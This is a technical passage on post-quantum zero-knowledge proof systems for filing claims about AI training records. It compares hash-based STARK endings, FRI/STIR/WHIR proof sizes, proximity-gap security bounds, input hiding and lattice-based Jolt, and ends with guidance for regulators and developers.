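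SP1's compressed proofs are safer than its first-stage proofs because the tables behind the compressed proofs describe the checking of earlier proofs, not the original program. Their size also limits how much they can leak. A 1.3-megabyte proof can't contain more than about one ten-thousandth of a model whose weights take 14 gigabytes. It could still contain a short secret, such as a training setting, and an observer could use the proof to test guesses about the inputs. The observer would have to guess every private input, which is feasible for one short file but not for a large secret dataset.

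Developers have several ways to deal with this:

- **File the proof under seal.** The regulator keeps the inner proof confidential and publishes only the wrapped one. The developer has to trust the regulator's security. It should also send the file with quantum-safe encryption.
- **Keep the proof and publish a salted hash.** The developer reveals the proof only to a court's expert if a dispute arises. Nothing leaks in the meantime, but the evidence is lost if the developer loses the file.
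- **Let an auditor check it on site.** The auditor brings a verifier to the developer's premises and leaves with nothing but a signed result. Nobody outside can repeat the check unless the developer also keeps the proof.
- **Give the program less to leak.** A program that compares documents with a list of excluded books could read their hashes instead of their text. The text then stays out of the proof, but the program no longer shows that the hashes came from the training data. Hashes can also reveal whether a known book is in the set.
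- **Make the last STARK zero-knowledge.** If the last stage hides its private inputs, earlier stages don't have to, because their proofs are among those inputs. The random entries add little work, since a table with millions of rows needs only a few hundred more.

The last option is the only one that lets everyone download and keep a proof safely. The prover also has to add random numbers to the Merkle tree's leaves so that an observer can't check guesses about the data against the leaves' hashes. Until RISC Zero has a written proof that its STARKs hide their inputs, a developer with valuable weights would be wise to file even those proofs under seal.

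Once a quantum-safe zero-knowledge wrapper is available, the regulator could wrap the sealed, archived STARK and publish the wrapped proof without asking the developer for anything more.

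## Ending with a hash-based proof

A second STARK can replace the pairing-based wrapper. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a prover, built for people who need to reclaim an Ethereum account after a quantum computer has exposed its signing key. The owner proves knowledge of the secret seed from which the wallet derived the key. The first STARK is 1.35 megabytes. Two more rounds of hash-based proving reduce it to about 189 kilobytes, and the last round also hides the seed. The final proof is about 700 times as large as a Groth16 proof, but Shor's algorithm doesn't help anyone forge it.

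The size of a hash-based proof depends mostly on how many places the verifier has to open in the prover's tables and how many bytes each opening takes.

### How FRI tests a table

FRI, the spot-check protocol inside most STARKs, lets a verifier check that all or nearly all the entries in a committed table are values of a single low-degree polynomial. It repeatedly *folds* the polynomial into a smaller one. Suppose the prover has committed to the values of P(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³.

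1. The prover separates the even and odd powers, so that P(x) = E(x²) + x·O(x²), with E(y) = 1 + 3y and O(y) = 2 + 4y.
2. A random number arrives, say 5. The prover computes E(y) + 5·O(y) = 11 + 23y and commits to a table of its values. This polynomial has half as many coefficients, and its table has half as many entries because x and −x have the same square.
3. Another random number, say 2, folds 11 + 23y into 11 + 2 × 23 = 57. The prover sends this constant openly.
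4. The verifier picks random places to check. At x = 2, the prover opens P(2) = 49 and P(−2) = −23. Half their sum is E(4) = 13, and their difference divided by 4 is O(4) = 18. The second table should therefore hold 13 + 5 × 18 = 103 at y = 4, which matches 11 + 23 × 4. The verifier checks the next fold in the same way.

If a cheating prover starts with a table that isn't close to any polynomial of the permitted degree and folds it correctly, the last table almost certainly won't be constant. If the prover swaps in a better table along the way, that table will disagree with the correct fold in many places, and each query has a good chance of landing on one of them.

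That chance depends on the *rate* ρ, which is 1 divided by the blow-up factor, and on the distance up to which the security argument holds. Under the unique-decoding theorems, a query can miss with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Beyond the unique-decoding distance, several permitted polynomials may lie close to the same table. A general theorem guarantees that their number stays small up to a classical limit called the *Johnson bound*, where the probability is √ρ. Under the most optimistic assumption, called *capacity*, the probability is ρ.

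| Basis for the security claim | Bits per query, factor 2 | Factor 4 | Factor 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding (proved) | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Johnson bound (proved) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Capacity (conjectured) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Real systems stay slightly inside the last two limits, so they need a few more queries than these figures suggest.

### From queries to kilobytes

Suppose a polynomial has 2²⁰ coefficients, hashes are 32 bytes, field elements are 16 bytes, and the target is 128 bits of security from the queries alone. Provers often combine more than two values in each fold, and the prover in this example combines 16. Three folds leave 256 coefficients, which the prover sends in full, using 4 kilobytes.

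With a blow-up factor of 2, the first table has 2²¹ entries. Each leaf of its Merkle tree holds the 16 entries that one fold combines, so the tree has 2¹⁷ leaves. The next two trees have 2¹³ and 2⁹ leaves. One query therefore needs 17 + 13 + 9 = 39 hashes, or 1,248 bytes, plus three leaves of 256 bytes each, which makes 2,016 bytes in total. At the Johnson bound, 128 bits of security requires 256 queries, so the proof is about 520 kilobytes.

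A factor of 16 adds three levels to each tree, which raises the size of a query to 2,304 bytes. But each query now adds two bits instead of half a bit, so 64 queries are enough and the proof shrinks to 152 kilobytes. The prover has to compute and hash eight times as many entries.

A real STARK also opens every column of its table at each queried row, which makes the proof larger. Provers offset some of this by sending hashes shared by several Merkle paths only once. That saves 10 to 15%, according to *The Definitive CSP*, a research plan for quantum-safe proofs that people could make on their phones.

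### STIR and WHIR

In FRI, each fold shrinks the polynomial and its table by the same factor, so the rate never changes and every query has to pass through every tree. STIR, a 2024 protocol by Arnon, Chiesa, Fenzi and Yogev, shrinks the table more slowly than the polynomial, so the rate falls.

In the example, each fold would still divide the number of coefficients by 16 but would only halve the table. The blow-up factor rises from 2 to 16 and then to 128, so the number of queries falls from 256 to 64 and then to 37. The later trees are taller than FRI's, with 16 and 15 levels instead of 13 and 9, but the verifier opens far fewer leaves. The proof takes about 285 kilobytes instead of 520.

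STIR needs an extra check because the new table covers different points from the old one, so the verifier can't compare their entries directly. The verifier calculates the value the folded polynomial should have at each queried point. The prover then shows that the new polynomial takes those values, using the same kind of division that PLONK uses to prove P(z) = y. The prover must also give the polynomial's value at a random point outside the table. When several polynomials lie close to one table, this value commits the prover to one of them.

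WHIR, by the same four researchers, also lowers the rate in every round. It carries a sumcheck claim through the folds, so a sumcheck-based prover can use it directly as a polynomial commitment. The two protocols need fewer queries and verify faster, according to *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* (2026).

| Blow-up factor at the start | FRI, unique decoding | FRI, Johnson bound | FRI, capacity | STIR, Johnson bound |
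|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 627 kB | 520 kB | 262 kB | 285 kB |
| 4 | 403 kB | 274 kB | 139 kB | 177 kB |
| 16 | 329 kB | 152 kB | 78 kB | 115 kB |

These are estimates for the single polynomial in the example. A higher factor helps least under unique decoding, where each query always adds less than one bit of security. SP1 Hypercube relies on unique decoding, which is one reason its proofs are large.

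### The conjecture behind the smallest proofs

Each fold mixes two tables using a random number, and an unlucky number could turn a bad table into one that passes. Theorems about *proximity gaps* limit this risk by showing that if either table is far from every permitted polynomial, the mixture is too, for all but a small share of the random numbers. Researchers had proved this up to the Johnson bound and conjectured that it held almost up to capacity. Many designers relied on the conjecture because it halves the number of queries.

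*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of the conjecture, including the one in the WHIR paper. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for the kind of table that STARKs over prime fields use. The counterexample applies only in a narrow band below capacity that shrinks as the table grows. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) showed that some tables over prime fields have long lists of nearby polynomials even at a fixed distance below capacity. This refutes a conjecture that the lists have constant length, but not the weaker claim that they stay manageable.

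The results have so far done modest damage to deployed systems. An episode of the Zero Knowledge podcast about the results, with Giacomo Fenzi and Antonio Sanso, describes a slight loss of conjectured security. The mildest fix is to adopt a weaker conjecture and add queries. SP1's programmers did this by setting their library's default number of queries 12% higher than the original conjecture required.

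Relying only on proved results adds more overhead. leanVM is a small zkVM for proving that many quantum-safe signatures are valid. According to *SNARK-Based Aggregation*, a page on Ethereum's post-quantum site, Ethereum's validators would need it because no known quantum-safe scheme can combine signatures directly, as their current scheme does. For a batch of 1,550 signatures, leanEthereum's *leanVM* reports that moving from the capacity conjecture to the proved Johnson bound raises the proof size from 176 to 338 KiB with a blow-up factor of 2, and from 126 to 228 KiB with a factor of 4. The larger factor makes the proof under the Johnson bound a third smaller, but the prover handles 27% fewer signatures per second.

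Mathematicians have since proved part of the conjecture. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026) gives an efficient way to list the polynomials near any table over a prime field, at distances approaching capacity. Building on that result, *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) proves a strong form of proximity gap at any fixed distance below capacity.

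Designers can't use this theorem to set parameters yet. For a table with n entries, it allows up to n^C unlucky random numbers, where C is a constant. Jeronimo doesn't claim that C is small enough for practical use. If C were 7, a table with 2²⁰ entries could have 2¹⁴⁰ unlucky numbers, more than a 128-bit field contains. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for progress, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the questions the prize covers.

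### Why more queries may not reach 128 bits

RISC Zero rates its STARK prover at 96 bits of security, and L2BEAT rates SP1 at 98. Brave New Coin's *Ethereum Shifts Focus From Speed to Security With New 2026 Deadline* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation gave teams that use zkVMs to prove Ethereum blocks three security milestones to meet by the end of 2026. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* describes the target as a strict 128-bit rule.

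If queries were the only limit, either product could reach 128 bits with about a third more of them, and a 200-kilobyte proof would grow to roughly 265 kilobytes. But more queries don't protect against an unlucky random number in a fold. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical bound on this risk as n/q for a table of n entries and a field of q elements. With n = 2²⁰ and q = 2¹²⁸, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁸, so the security argument can't establish more than 108 bits, however many places the verifier opens.

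Designers usually respond with a larger field or more grinding. leanVM's benchmarks draw their random numbers from a field of about 155 bits, built from five KoalaBear elements. With four, the field would be about 124 bits, and the classical bound for the same table would be capped at 104 bits. Using five instead of four makes each element of the larger field take 25% more space.

Chiesa and colleagues propose a different way of mixing the tables. The verifier asks for f(x) + (α + βx)·g(x), with α and β random, instead of f(x) + α·g(x). They prove that this reduces the error to about 2⁻¹²² in the 128-bit example at a blow-up factor of 4, even close to the Johnson bound. In a small example protocol where the prover sends 4,096 coefficients, the new method lets the field shrink from 160 to 136 bits at the same security target, which cuts the message from 80 to 68 KiB.

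The hash can also limit security. A hash of eight KoalaBear elements has about 248 bits, so finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁴ steps. leanEthereum gives this as the reason leanVM has about 124 bits of proved security rather than 128. Jin and colleagues use a hash of the same length. They calculate 128 to 130 bits of security for each layer of their proof, but leave out the hash and the effects of combining the layers.

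### What recursion can and can't shrink

Merging proofs through recursion greatly reduces the size of a general zkVM's output. *PQ provers for P2PKH outputs*, a post on a Bitcoin research forum, benchmarks a program that checks a Bitcoin signature without revealing the public key. On an M2 Max laptop, RISC Zero took two minutes to produce a 2-megabyte proof, and SP1 took one minute to produce a 10-megabyte proof. These proofs are about eight to ten times as large as the same products' merged proofs, so the benchmark probably measured them before merging. Unmerged proofs become impractically large for longer programs. An SP1 proof for verifying one SPHINCS+ signature, a quantum-safe type that takes many hashes to check, was about 2.4 gigabytes.

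Recursion eventually stops shrinking the proof, and no number of rounds will bring it down to a few hundred bytes, because each new STARK needs its own Merkle paths. When leanVM proves that it checked a single earlier proof, the new proof is still 278 KiB at a blow-up factor of 2. Merging four earlier proofs takes 308 KiB, so combining many claims adds little to the size.

Much smaller hash-based proofs exist, but with weaker security settings. *The Definitive CSP* lists a 14-kilobyte proof from a prover called Spartan-WHIR. The proof targets 80 bits of security, relies on the capacity conjecture and starts with a blow-up factor of 64. Grinding supplies up to 30 of the 80 bits, so the first round needs only nine queries at six bits each. At the Johnson bound, with the same grinding and a target of 128 bits, the first round would need 33 queries.

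| Proof | What it shows | Security setting | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanVM, factor 2 | 1,550 valid signatures | About 124 bits, proved | 338 KiB |
| leanVM, factor 4 | 1,550 valid signatures | About 124 bits, proved | 228 KiB |
| leanVM, factor 2 | 1,550 valid signatures | Capacity conjecture | 176 KiB |
| leanVM, factor 4 | 1,550 valid signatures | Capacity conjecture | 126 KiB |
| Jin and colleagues | A secret seed produced an Ethereum account's key | 128–130 bits per layer, calculated at the Johnson bound | 189 kB |
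| Spartan-WHIR | A small benchmark statement | 80 bits, capacity conjecture | 14 kB |
| RISC Zero, apparently unmerged | A valid Bitcoin signature under a hidden key | Not stated in the benchmark | 2 MB |
| SP1, apparently unmerged | A valid Bitcoin signature under a hidden key | Not stated in the benchmark | 10 MB |

Recursion could also shrink hash-based proofs from specialised AI provers, such as the 6.25-megabyte proof for one transformer block that Xia and colleagues measured. A general zkVM could run that proof's verifier, which took 2.4 seconds, or roughly 7 billion processor cycles. A group of machines that proves 10 million cycles a second would need about 12 minutes to prove that run, while the original proof took 9.3 seconds to make. A recursion circuit designed for that verifier would be much faster, but someone would have to write and audit it.

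### Hiding the inputs in the last stage

Jin and colleagues make only the last STARK zero-knowledge. Their first two proofs could reveal something about the seed, so the wallet keeps them on the owner's device.

In the last stage, the prover adds random values to its tables and Merkle leaves. The finished proof opens at most 45 values from each private column. Each of these columns contains 16,384 random values, far more than it needs to hide the private entries. Two proofs from the same seed differ in every value they open.

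The researchers proved that the interactive protocol behind this stage hides its inputs from a verifier who follows the rules. They assume, but haven't proved, that the final single-message proof also hides the inputs from someone with a quantum computer. Groth16 doesn't need this assumption to keep its inputs secret.

A developer could publish a training claim in the same way, though SP1 would first need a new last stage. The client-side project still has to add zero knowledge and measure how much larger this will make its proofs.

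### Poseidon or SHA-256

SP1, RISC Zero and the seed prover of Jin et al. all use hashes from the Poseidon family, which keep recursion fast. Anyone who learned to find collisions in such a hash could change a table after committing to it and so forge a STARK proof. Neither a pairing-based wrapper nor a final STARK that uses SHA-256 would prevent this, because the forger could attack an earlier stage.

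On 13 August 2026, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, posted that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon on Ethereum's base layer in favor of SHA or BLAKE, another family of conventional hashes. Ivezic's *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026) reports the announcement but stresses that it came from one researcher and that Ethereum's developers haven't formally agreed to the change. Existing zkVMs don't have to make the same change.

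Nobody has published a practical attack on the recommended full-strength versions of Poseidon. But in February, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said an Ethereum Foundation research programme had found problems in Poseidon2. He thought it might need more rounds, or that Ethereum should go back to the original Poseidon. The Foundation had announced up to about $1.36 million in prizes and grants, yet researchers still couldn't say with confidence how much computation an attack on the full function would take. *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"*, from Simula, an institute that worked on one of the funded projects, also describes knowledge of the hash's security as still evolving. More reassuringly, when Anthropic's researchers set the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to work on Poseidon, it improved on known attacks by less than a factor of ten.

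Ivezic attributes the change of plan mainly to faster provers. In a *binary field*, where 1 + 1 = 0, the bit operations that make SHA-256 slow to prove in other fields are ordinary arithmetic. Flock, a binary-field prover that Bünz, Rothblum and Wang released in June 2026, can prove 42,100 SHA-256 steps a second on one laptop core. The 152-kilobyte FRI proof in the earlier example has 64 × 48 = 3,072 hashes in its Merkle paths, which Flock could prove in less than a tenth of a second. But Flock is still a prototype, and it proves batches of one fixed circuit, not whole programs.

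Rothblum, writing on Succinct's blog, argues that Poseidon and similar hashes have had much less testing than SHA-256, and that their algebraic structure has repeatedly made attacks possible. He also objects that such a hash is efficient only over the field it was designed for, which ties its users to that field.

Switching to binary fields makes proofs harder to shrink. Chiesa and colleagues report that other researchers have ruled out a general proximity gap of the usual strength beyond the Johnson bound for some binary-field tables. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* also proves limits at that bound for fields of this kind. Designers who choose conventional hashes should therefore plan on Johnson-bound sizes. Prime-field proofs might still shrink if someone improves on Jeronimo's constants. leanVM has already moved to a 192-bit binary field, according to Chiesa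 and colleagues, so its published sizes for KoalaBear may not apply to the new version.

### Checking the proof on Ethereum without a wrapper

A contract can check a hash-based proof directly, but this takes far more gas than checking a Groth16 proof. *The Definitive CSP* cites about 5 million gas for a StarkNet proof in 2021 and 1.9 million for an experimental WHIR verifier, which may not have used 128-bit settings. The project's own target is less than 1 million, compared with the 348,000 it gives for Groth16.

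Gas charges for data make that target hard to reach. After the basic transaction fee, a million gas covers at most about 24 kilobytes at the current minimum of 40 gas per byte. The limit would fall to 15 kilobytes at the 64 gas per byte planned for Glamsterdam, and to 10 kilobytes at the 96 gas per byte in the later draft. The 14-kilobyte Spartan-WHIR proof fits within the first two limits, but a version with 128 bits of proved security would probably exceed all three.

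Developers can also save gas by setting the last bits of every hash to zero, since Ethereum charges less for zero bytes. This reduces the data by another 15 to 18%, according to the project's plan, but it weakens the hash. A hash cut to 160 bits has only 80 bits of collision resistance.

*HFIPay* (Wang, 2026) instead offers two provers. It lets people send cryptocurrency to an email address, and the recipient claims it with a zero-knowledge proof. One prover produces a 128-byte Groth16 proof that contracts can check for about 241,000 gas. The other produces a STARK proof and is designed with quantum attacks in mind.

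Jin and colleagues put their verifier into a modified version of Ethereum's node software, where it checks a seed proof in 38 milliseconds. Ethereum does not define a gas cost for this operation, so they based one on the time that its existing curve operations take. Verification comes to 5.7 million gas, and the whole transaction to 8.7 million. Six of these transactions would fit in an Ethereum block. Merging four owners' proofs into one STARK of the same size reduces the total to 3.8 million gas per owner.

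At the later draft's rate of 96 gas per byte, the data charge alone would put both this transaction and one carrying RISC Zero's inner proof above the gas cap, unless Ethereum priced these proofs separately.

*Native proof verification* would avoid most of that charge by keeping the proof out of the transaction. The transaction would contain only a hash of the program, the name of the proof system and a hash of the public output. The proof would be sent alongside the transaction to the *builder*, the party that assembles the next block. The builder would check the proof and fold it into one recursive proof for the whole block. A contract would then read the hashes through new instructions and compare them with the values it expects.

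Node developers could fix a faulty verifier with an ordinary software update, so each project wouldn't have to replace its own contract. Across the five blockchain projects in the proposal's survey, 39% of the contract code verifies proofs and could be removed. A contract could also require hash-based proofs of the same claim from two different zkVMs.

According to the proposal, quantum-safe proofs may be so large that Ethereum could handle only one in each 12-second slot. That would allow 7,200 a day, which is plenty for training claims, but blockchain projects that post proofs to Ethereum throughout the day would compete for the same slots.

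## Replacing curves with lattices

Hash-based proofs stay large because they include Merkle paths. Lattice commitments need no Merkle trees, and nobody knows how to break them with a quantum computer. In September 2026, the developers of Jolt, a zkVM, released a version that uses lattices instead of elliptic curves, with proofs under 100 kilobytes. These proofs don't yet hide private inputs, a limitation that matters more for a filed training claim than the smaller size does.

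### Committing to small numbers

The simplest lattice commitment, which Nguyen, in *Towards Fast Verification*, traces to a 1996 paper by Ajtai, multiplies a list of small numbers s by a public random matrix A:

t = A·s modulo q.

The result t is the commitment. In a toy version, A is the single row (20, 33), q is 97, and each number in s must be between 0 and 3. The commitment to (3, 1) is 3 × 20 + 1 × 33 = 93.

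Without the size limit, a cheat could change the second number to 2 and solve for the first. This gives (45, 2), which the limit rules out because 45 is too large. The pair would otherwise pass, since 45 × 20 + 2 × 33 = 966, which is also 93 modulo 97. A limit of 7 would be too loose, because (1, 0) and (4, 7) both commit to 20. Their difference is (3, 7), and A·(3, 7) is 0 modulo 97.

The same subtraction turns any commitment with two openings into a short, non-zero vector z with A·z = 0. Finding such a vector for a random matrix is the *Short Integer Solution* (SIS) problem. Practical systems use *Module-SIS*, in which each entry is a polynomial instead of a number, because this makes the matrix more compact and the multiplication faster. As with a hash, the commitment is much shorter than the data, so collisions exist, but finding one should be infeasible.

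Someone who chose (3, 7) first and built the matrix around it would know a collision. Designers can prevent this by generating the matrix from a public seed, so they don't need a secret ceremony.

Shor's algorithm finds hidden repeating patterns. The toy commitment repeats too, since adding (3, 7) to any vector doesn't change the result, but ordinary algebra is enough to find the pattern. Every vector with A·z = 0 is a combination of (42, 1) and (97, 0). These vectors form a regular grid, the *lattice*, and the hard part is finding a short one. With two coordinates, trying multiples of (42, 1) soon leads to (3, 7). With thousands, the best known methods take exponential time, and quantum search lowers the exponent by only about a tenth, though better methods may exist.

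Committing to small numbers takes little computation. The prover skips a column of A when the matching number is 0 and adds the column once when it is 1. It splits larger numbers into binary digits first, so a 32-bit number takes 32 entries and a single bit takes one. Nguyen and Setty (2026) call this property "pay-per-bit" in *Neo and SuperNeo*. Many of Jolt's tables have a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so committing to a 256-entry row takes one addition.

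### From LaBRADOR to Akita

A commitment to a secret vector s is short, but the simplest way to open it is to send all of s. *LaBRADOR* (Beullens and Seiler) avoids this by repeatedly combining parts of s.

1. The prover splits the vector into parts and commits to each. In the toy system, the parts (3, 1) and (2, 3) have commitments 93 and 42.
2. The verifier picks small random multipliers, say 1 and 2.
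3. The prover combines the parts into (3, 1) + 2 × (2, 3) = (7, 7). Its commitment must be 93 + 2 × 42 = 177, or 80 modulo 97, and A·(7, 7) is indeed 80.
4. The prover doesn't send the combined vector. It treats the vector as a new, smaller secret and starts again.

The numbers grow along the way, and 7 exceeds the limit of 3, so the prover splits (7, 7) into (3, 3) + 4 × (1, 1), where both vectors are within the limit. It must also prove that the original vector was short. The verifier picks 256 random sums of the vector's entries, with each entry multiplied by −1, 0 or 1. If all 256 sums are small, the vector is almost certainly short. The length limit this test proves is only about twice the vector's true length.

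After six or seven rounds, the remaining vector is small enough to send. Beullens and Seiler report a 47-kilobyte proof for about a thousand constraints and a 58-kilobyte proof for about a million. However, the verifier's computation grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

*Greyhound* (Nguyen and Seiler) turned this method into a polynomial commitment. It arranges the coefficients in a square table, so the verifier's work grows with the square root of the number of coefficients. For a polynomial with 2³⁰ coefficients, about a billion, one processor core took 132 seconds to commit, 41 seconds to make a 53-kilobyte proof of the polynomial's value at one point, and 2.8 seconds to check it. *Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) made checking 12.5 times as fast by adding sumcheck. Hachi led directly to Akita, the commitment in the new Jolt.

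Other researchers use step 3 for *folding*, which merges claims about many steps of a computation into one claim of the same kind. LatticeFold+ and SuperNeo are folding schemes, so they don't produce a finished proof. A separate proof system still has to prove the final merged claim.

| System | What it does | Reported proof size |
|---|---|---|
| LaBRADOR | Compresses a proof about one large set of constraints | 58 KB for 2²⁰ constraints |
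| Greyhound | Commits to a polynomial and proves its values | 53 KB for 2³⁰ coefficients |
| Hachi | Does the same, with faster checking | About 55 KB |
| LatticeFold+, SuperNeo | Merge many steps into one claim | Depends on the final proof system |
| Akita | Provides the polynomial commitment for a zkVM | 65–80 KB |

### Lattice Jolt

Jolt proves programs with sumcheck. Its default commitment scheme is still Dory, which relies on pairings over the BN254 curve, so Jolt's default proofs depend on pairings even without a wrapper. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* announced the version that replaces Dory with Akita. The firm develops Jolt and invests in the industry, so it has an interest in the result. The blockchain company LayerZero (2026), which led the work on Akita, reports proofs of 65 to 80 kilobytes.

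| | Jolt with Dory | Jolt with Akita |
|---|---|---|
| Size of field elements | 254 bits | 128 bits |
| Cycles proved per second, laptop processor | Over 1 million | Over 2 million |
| Cycles proved per second, with the laptop's graphics chip | About 4 million | Over 10 million |
| Prover memory per cycle | About 300 bytes | About 200 bytes |
| Hides private inputs | Optional | Not yet |

Most of the speed-up comes from the smaller field, since multiplying numbers half as long takes about a quarter of the work. Akita is designed for 128 bits of security. When proving a billion steps over a field of this size, a hash-based system loses about 30 bits of security, according to a16z crypto, but Jolt loses only a few because sumcheck needs about 30 rounds instead of a billion.

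Jolt was one of the six systems in which OtterSec found missing inputs to the Fiat–Shamir hash. *Jolt Alpha*, a16z crypto's documentation for Jolt, describes tests for this kind of error. A test alters a proof so that one claim is false but the equations still balance under the old random challenges. The real verifier must then compute different challenges and reject the proof. The developers also have machine-checked proofs that the processor instructions for adding, subtracting and multiplying field elements are correct, but these cover a small part of the code. The documentation's pages on recursion and blockchain verification are still placeholders.

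### Hiding the inputs

Sumcheck leaks information because the prover sends partial totals openly. In the earlier example with the table 1, 2, 3, 4, the first message was 4 + 2x, which reveals that the first and third entries add up to 4 and the second and fourth add up to 6.

With Dory, Jolt can hide these messages in Pedersen commitments and prove that the hidden values pass the checks. But Pedersen commitments rely on elliptic curves, so combining them with Akita would let a quantum computer forge proofs again. In September, a16z crypto promised a companion paper that adds zero knowledge to the lattice version. According to the documentation, users still can't switch on Akita and zero knowledge together, and private inputs may be extractable from a proof without zero knowledge.

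*LatticeBlindFold* (Dall'Ava, 2026) shows why hiding is harder with lattices. A prover normally hides a number by adding a random one, but with lattices the sum has to stay small. If the secret is between 0 and 3 and the random number is between 0 and 99, a sum of 0 reveals that the secret is 0, and a sum of 102 reveals that it is 3. The prover can discard any sum below 3 or above 99 and try again. Every remaining sum is equally likely for all four secrets, but the sum can be 33 times the largest secret.

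Larger sums have more digits, and each digit adds work. Dall'Ava's version of SuperNeo needs 26 to 31 digits, while the original needs a small fixed number. Dall'Ava's version covers one interactive step and lacks the final proof that a usable product would need. According to Dall'Ava, SuperNeo and LatticeFold+ themselves leak information about the private data. *Jindo* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a lattice commitment designed to hide the values it opens, so researchers have some of the parts needed for a zero-knowledge system.

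### Wrapper or replacement

LaBRADOR could prove constraints that describe a STARK verifier, but it would make a poor wrapper. The work of LaBRADOR's verifier grows with the number of constraints, so checking the wrapper would probably take longer than checking the STARK.

Lattice Jolt could instead run the STARK verifier as an ordinary program. RISC Zero's verifier takes up to 24 milliseconds, or roughly 70 million cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor. Proving that run would take about 7 seconds and 14 gigabytes of memory at Jolt's reported speed with a graphics chip. The cycle count could be several times higher, because Jolt's virtual processor lacks the special instructions of a modern chip. The final proof would be less than half the size of the 200-kilobyte STARK, but it wouldn't hide that STARK from the reader.

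A developer who wants a lattice proof would therefore do better to run the original checking program in Jolt, which replaces the whole prover. Jolt accepts ordinary Rust, so the program would need only modest changes. Its documentation gives about 32 cycles per byte for SHA-256, so proving the hashes of a gigabyte of training documents would take a little under an hour at 10 million cycles a second. A laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory could cover about 20 megabytes of text in each proof. Jolt can't yet merge proofs, so the developer would have to file about 50 of them, totaling less than 5 megabytes. Repeating the training of a large model in Jolt would still be far too slow.

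Lattices could help more inside the specialised AI provers. Most of these already use sumcheck, so developers could keep that part and replace the curve-based commitment. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes a system for proving the outputs of AI models that uses a pairing-based commitment, and lists replacing it with Hachi as future work. The hash-based alternative that Xia and colleagues tested produced a 6.25-megabyte proof for one transformer block, about a hundred times the size of a Hachi proof. Model weights also suit lattice commitments, because these provers convert them to fixed-point integers, which can be fairly small. Nobody has yet published measurements of a complete training prover built this way, and such a prover would need zero knowledge to protect the weights.

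### How far to trust Module-SIS

The strongest evidence for lattice assumptions is how many people depend on them. ML-DSA, the signature standard, relies on Module-SIS and a related problem, Module-LWE. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that major browsers already use by default, also relies on Module-LWE. An attack on either problem would be valuable, so many cryptographers have looked for one. In signatures, lattices are replacing curves more widely than hashes are, and a16z crypto expects the same to happen in proofs. It also points out that many hash-based systems depend on newer algebraic hashes and unproven conjectures.

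Even so, Beullens and Seiler call Module-SIS a stronger assumption than those behind hash-based proofs. A lattice proof also needs a hash function to produce its random challenges, so it still relies on hash assumptions. The hash can be a conventional one such as SHA-256, at least until the proof's developers add recursion.

Nguyen and Seiler note that several earlier polynomial commitments relied on a lattice assumption about what a prover must know, which other researchers later broke with both classical and quantum methods. New designs continue to introduce variants of these assumptions. The scheme in *Grand Danois* (Kallesoe and Khoshakhlagh, 2026) makes checking much faster by giving the public matrix extra structure, but it relies on "vanishing SIS", a newer problem than Module-SIS. A regulator would need to know which problem a product's security relies on.

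In April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University published a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten even LWE, one of the standard problems, but other researchers found a fatal error in the algorithm eight days later.

Public review can also miss a weakness for years. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys that was designed to be quantum-safe, entered NIST's standards competition in 2017. In 2022, Castryck and Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a secret isogeny, a special kind of map between elliptic curves, so the attack doesn't weaken Module-SIS. But SIKE had been under review for five years by then, and LaBRADOR dates only from 2023. In *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding*, Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026) present what they describe as the first benchmarked lattice folding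 scheme for proving a computation step by step.

A lattice-based proof system can also fail even if Module-SIS is hard. Its verifier must check that a vector is short, which hash-based verifiers don't need to do. If a programmer left out that check, a cheating prover could open the toy commitment to (45, 2) without solving any hard problem.

### Comparison for a filed training claim

| | Hash-based ending | Lattice Jolt |
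|---|---|---|
| Proof size | About 190 to 200 kB | Under 100 KB |
| Hides private inputs | Yes in the seed prover of Jin and colleagues; RISC Zero's design aims to | Not yet |
| Main assumptions | Hash functions, often including Poseidon | Module-SIS and a hash function |
| Merging proofs of a long run | In regular use | Unfinished |
| Experience in use | Several years | Released in September 2026 |

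A lattice proof would save a regulator about a gigabyte across 10,000 filings, which is too little to matter. The developer would gain more from the faster prover. But an attack discovered in 2035 would let people forge lattice proofs, and a court would then need evidence of when the developer made the filed proof. The same could happen to a STARK, especially one that uses Poseidon, but a STARK that uses only SHA-256 would rest on older and simpler assumptions.

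The hash-based proof is therefore safer to file for a claim about training records in 2026. A developer with an especially important claim could run the same checking program in both RISC Zero and Lattice Jolt and file both proofs, since the two systems use different commitments. The developer should file the Lattice Jolt proof under seal until that system can hide its inputs.
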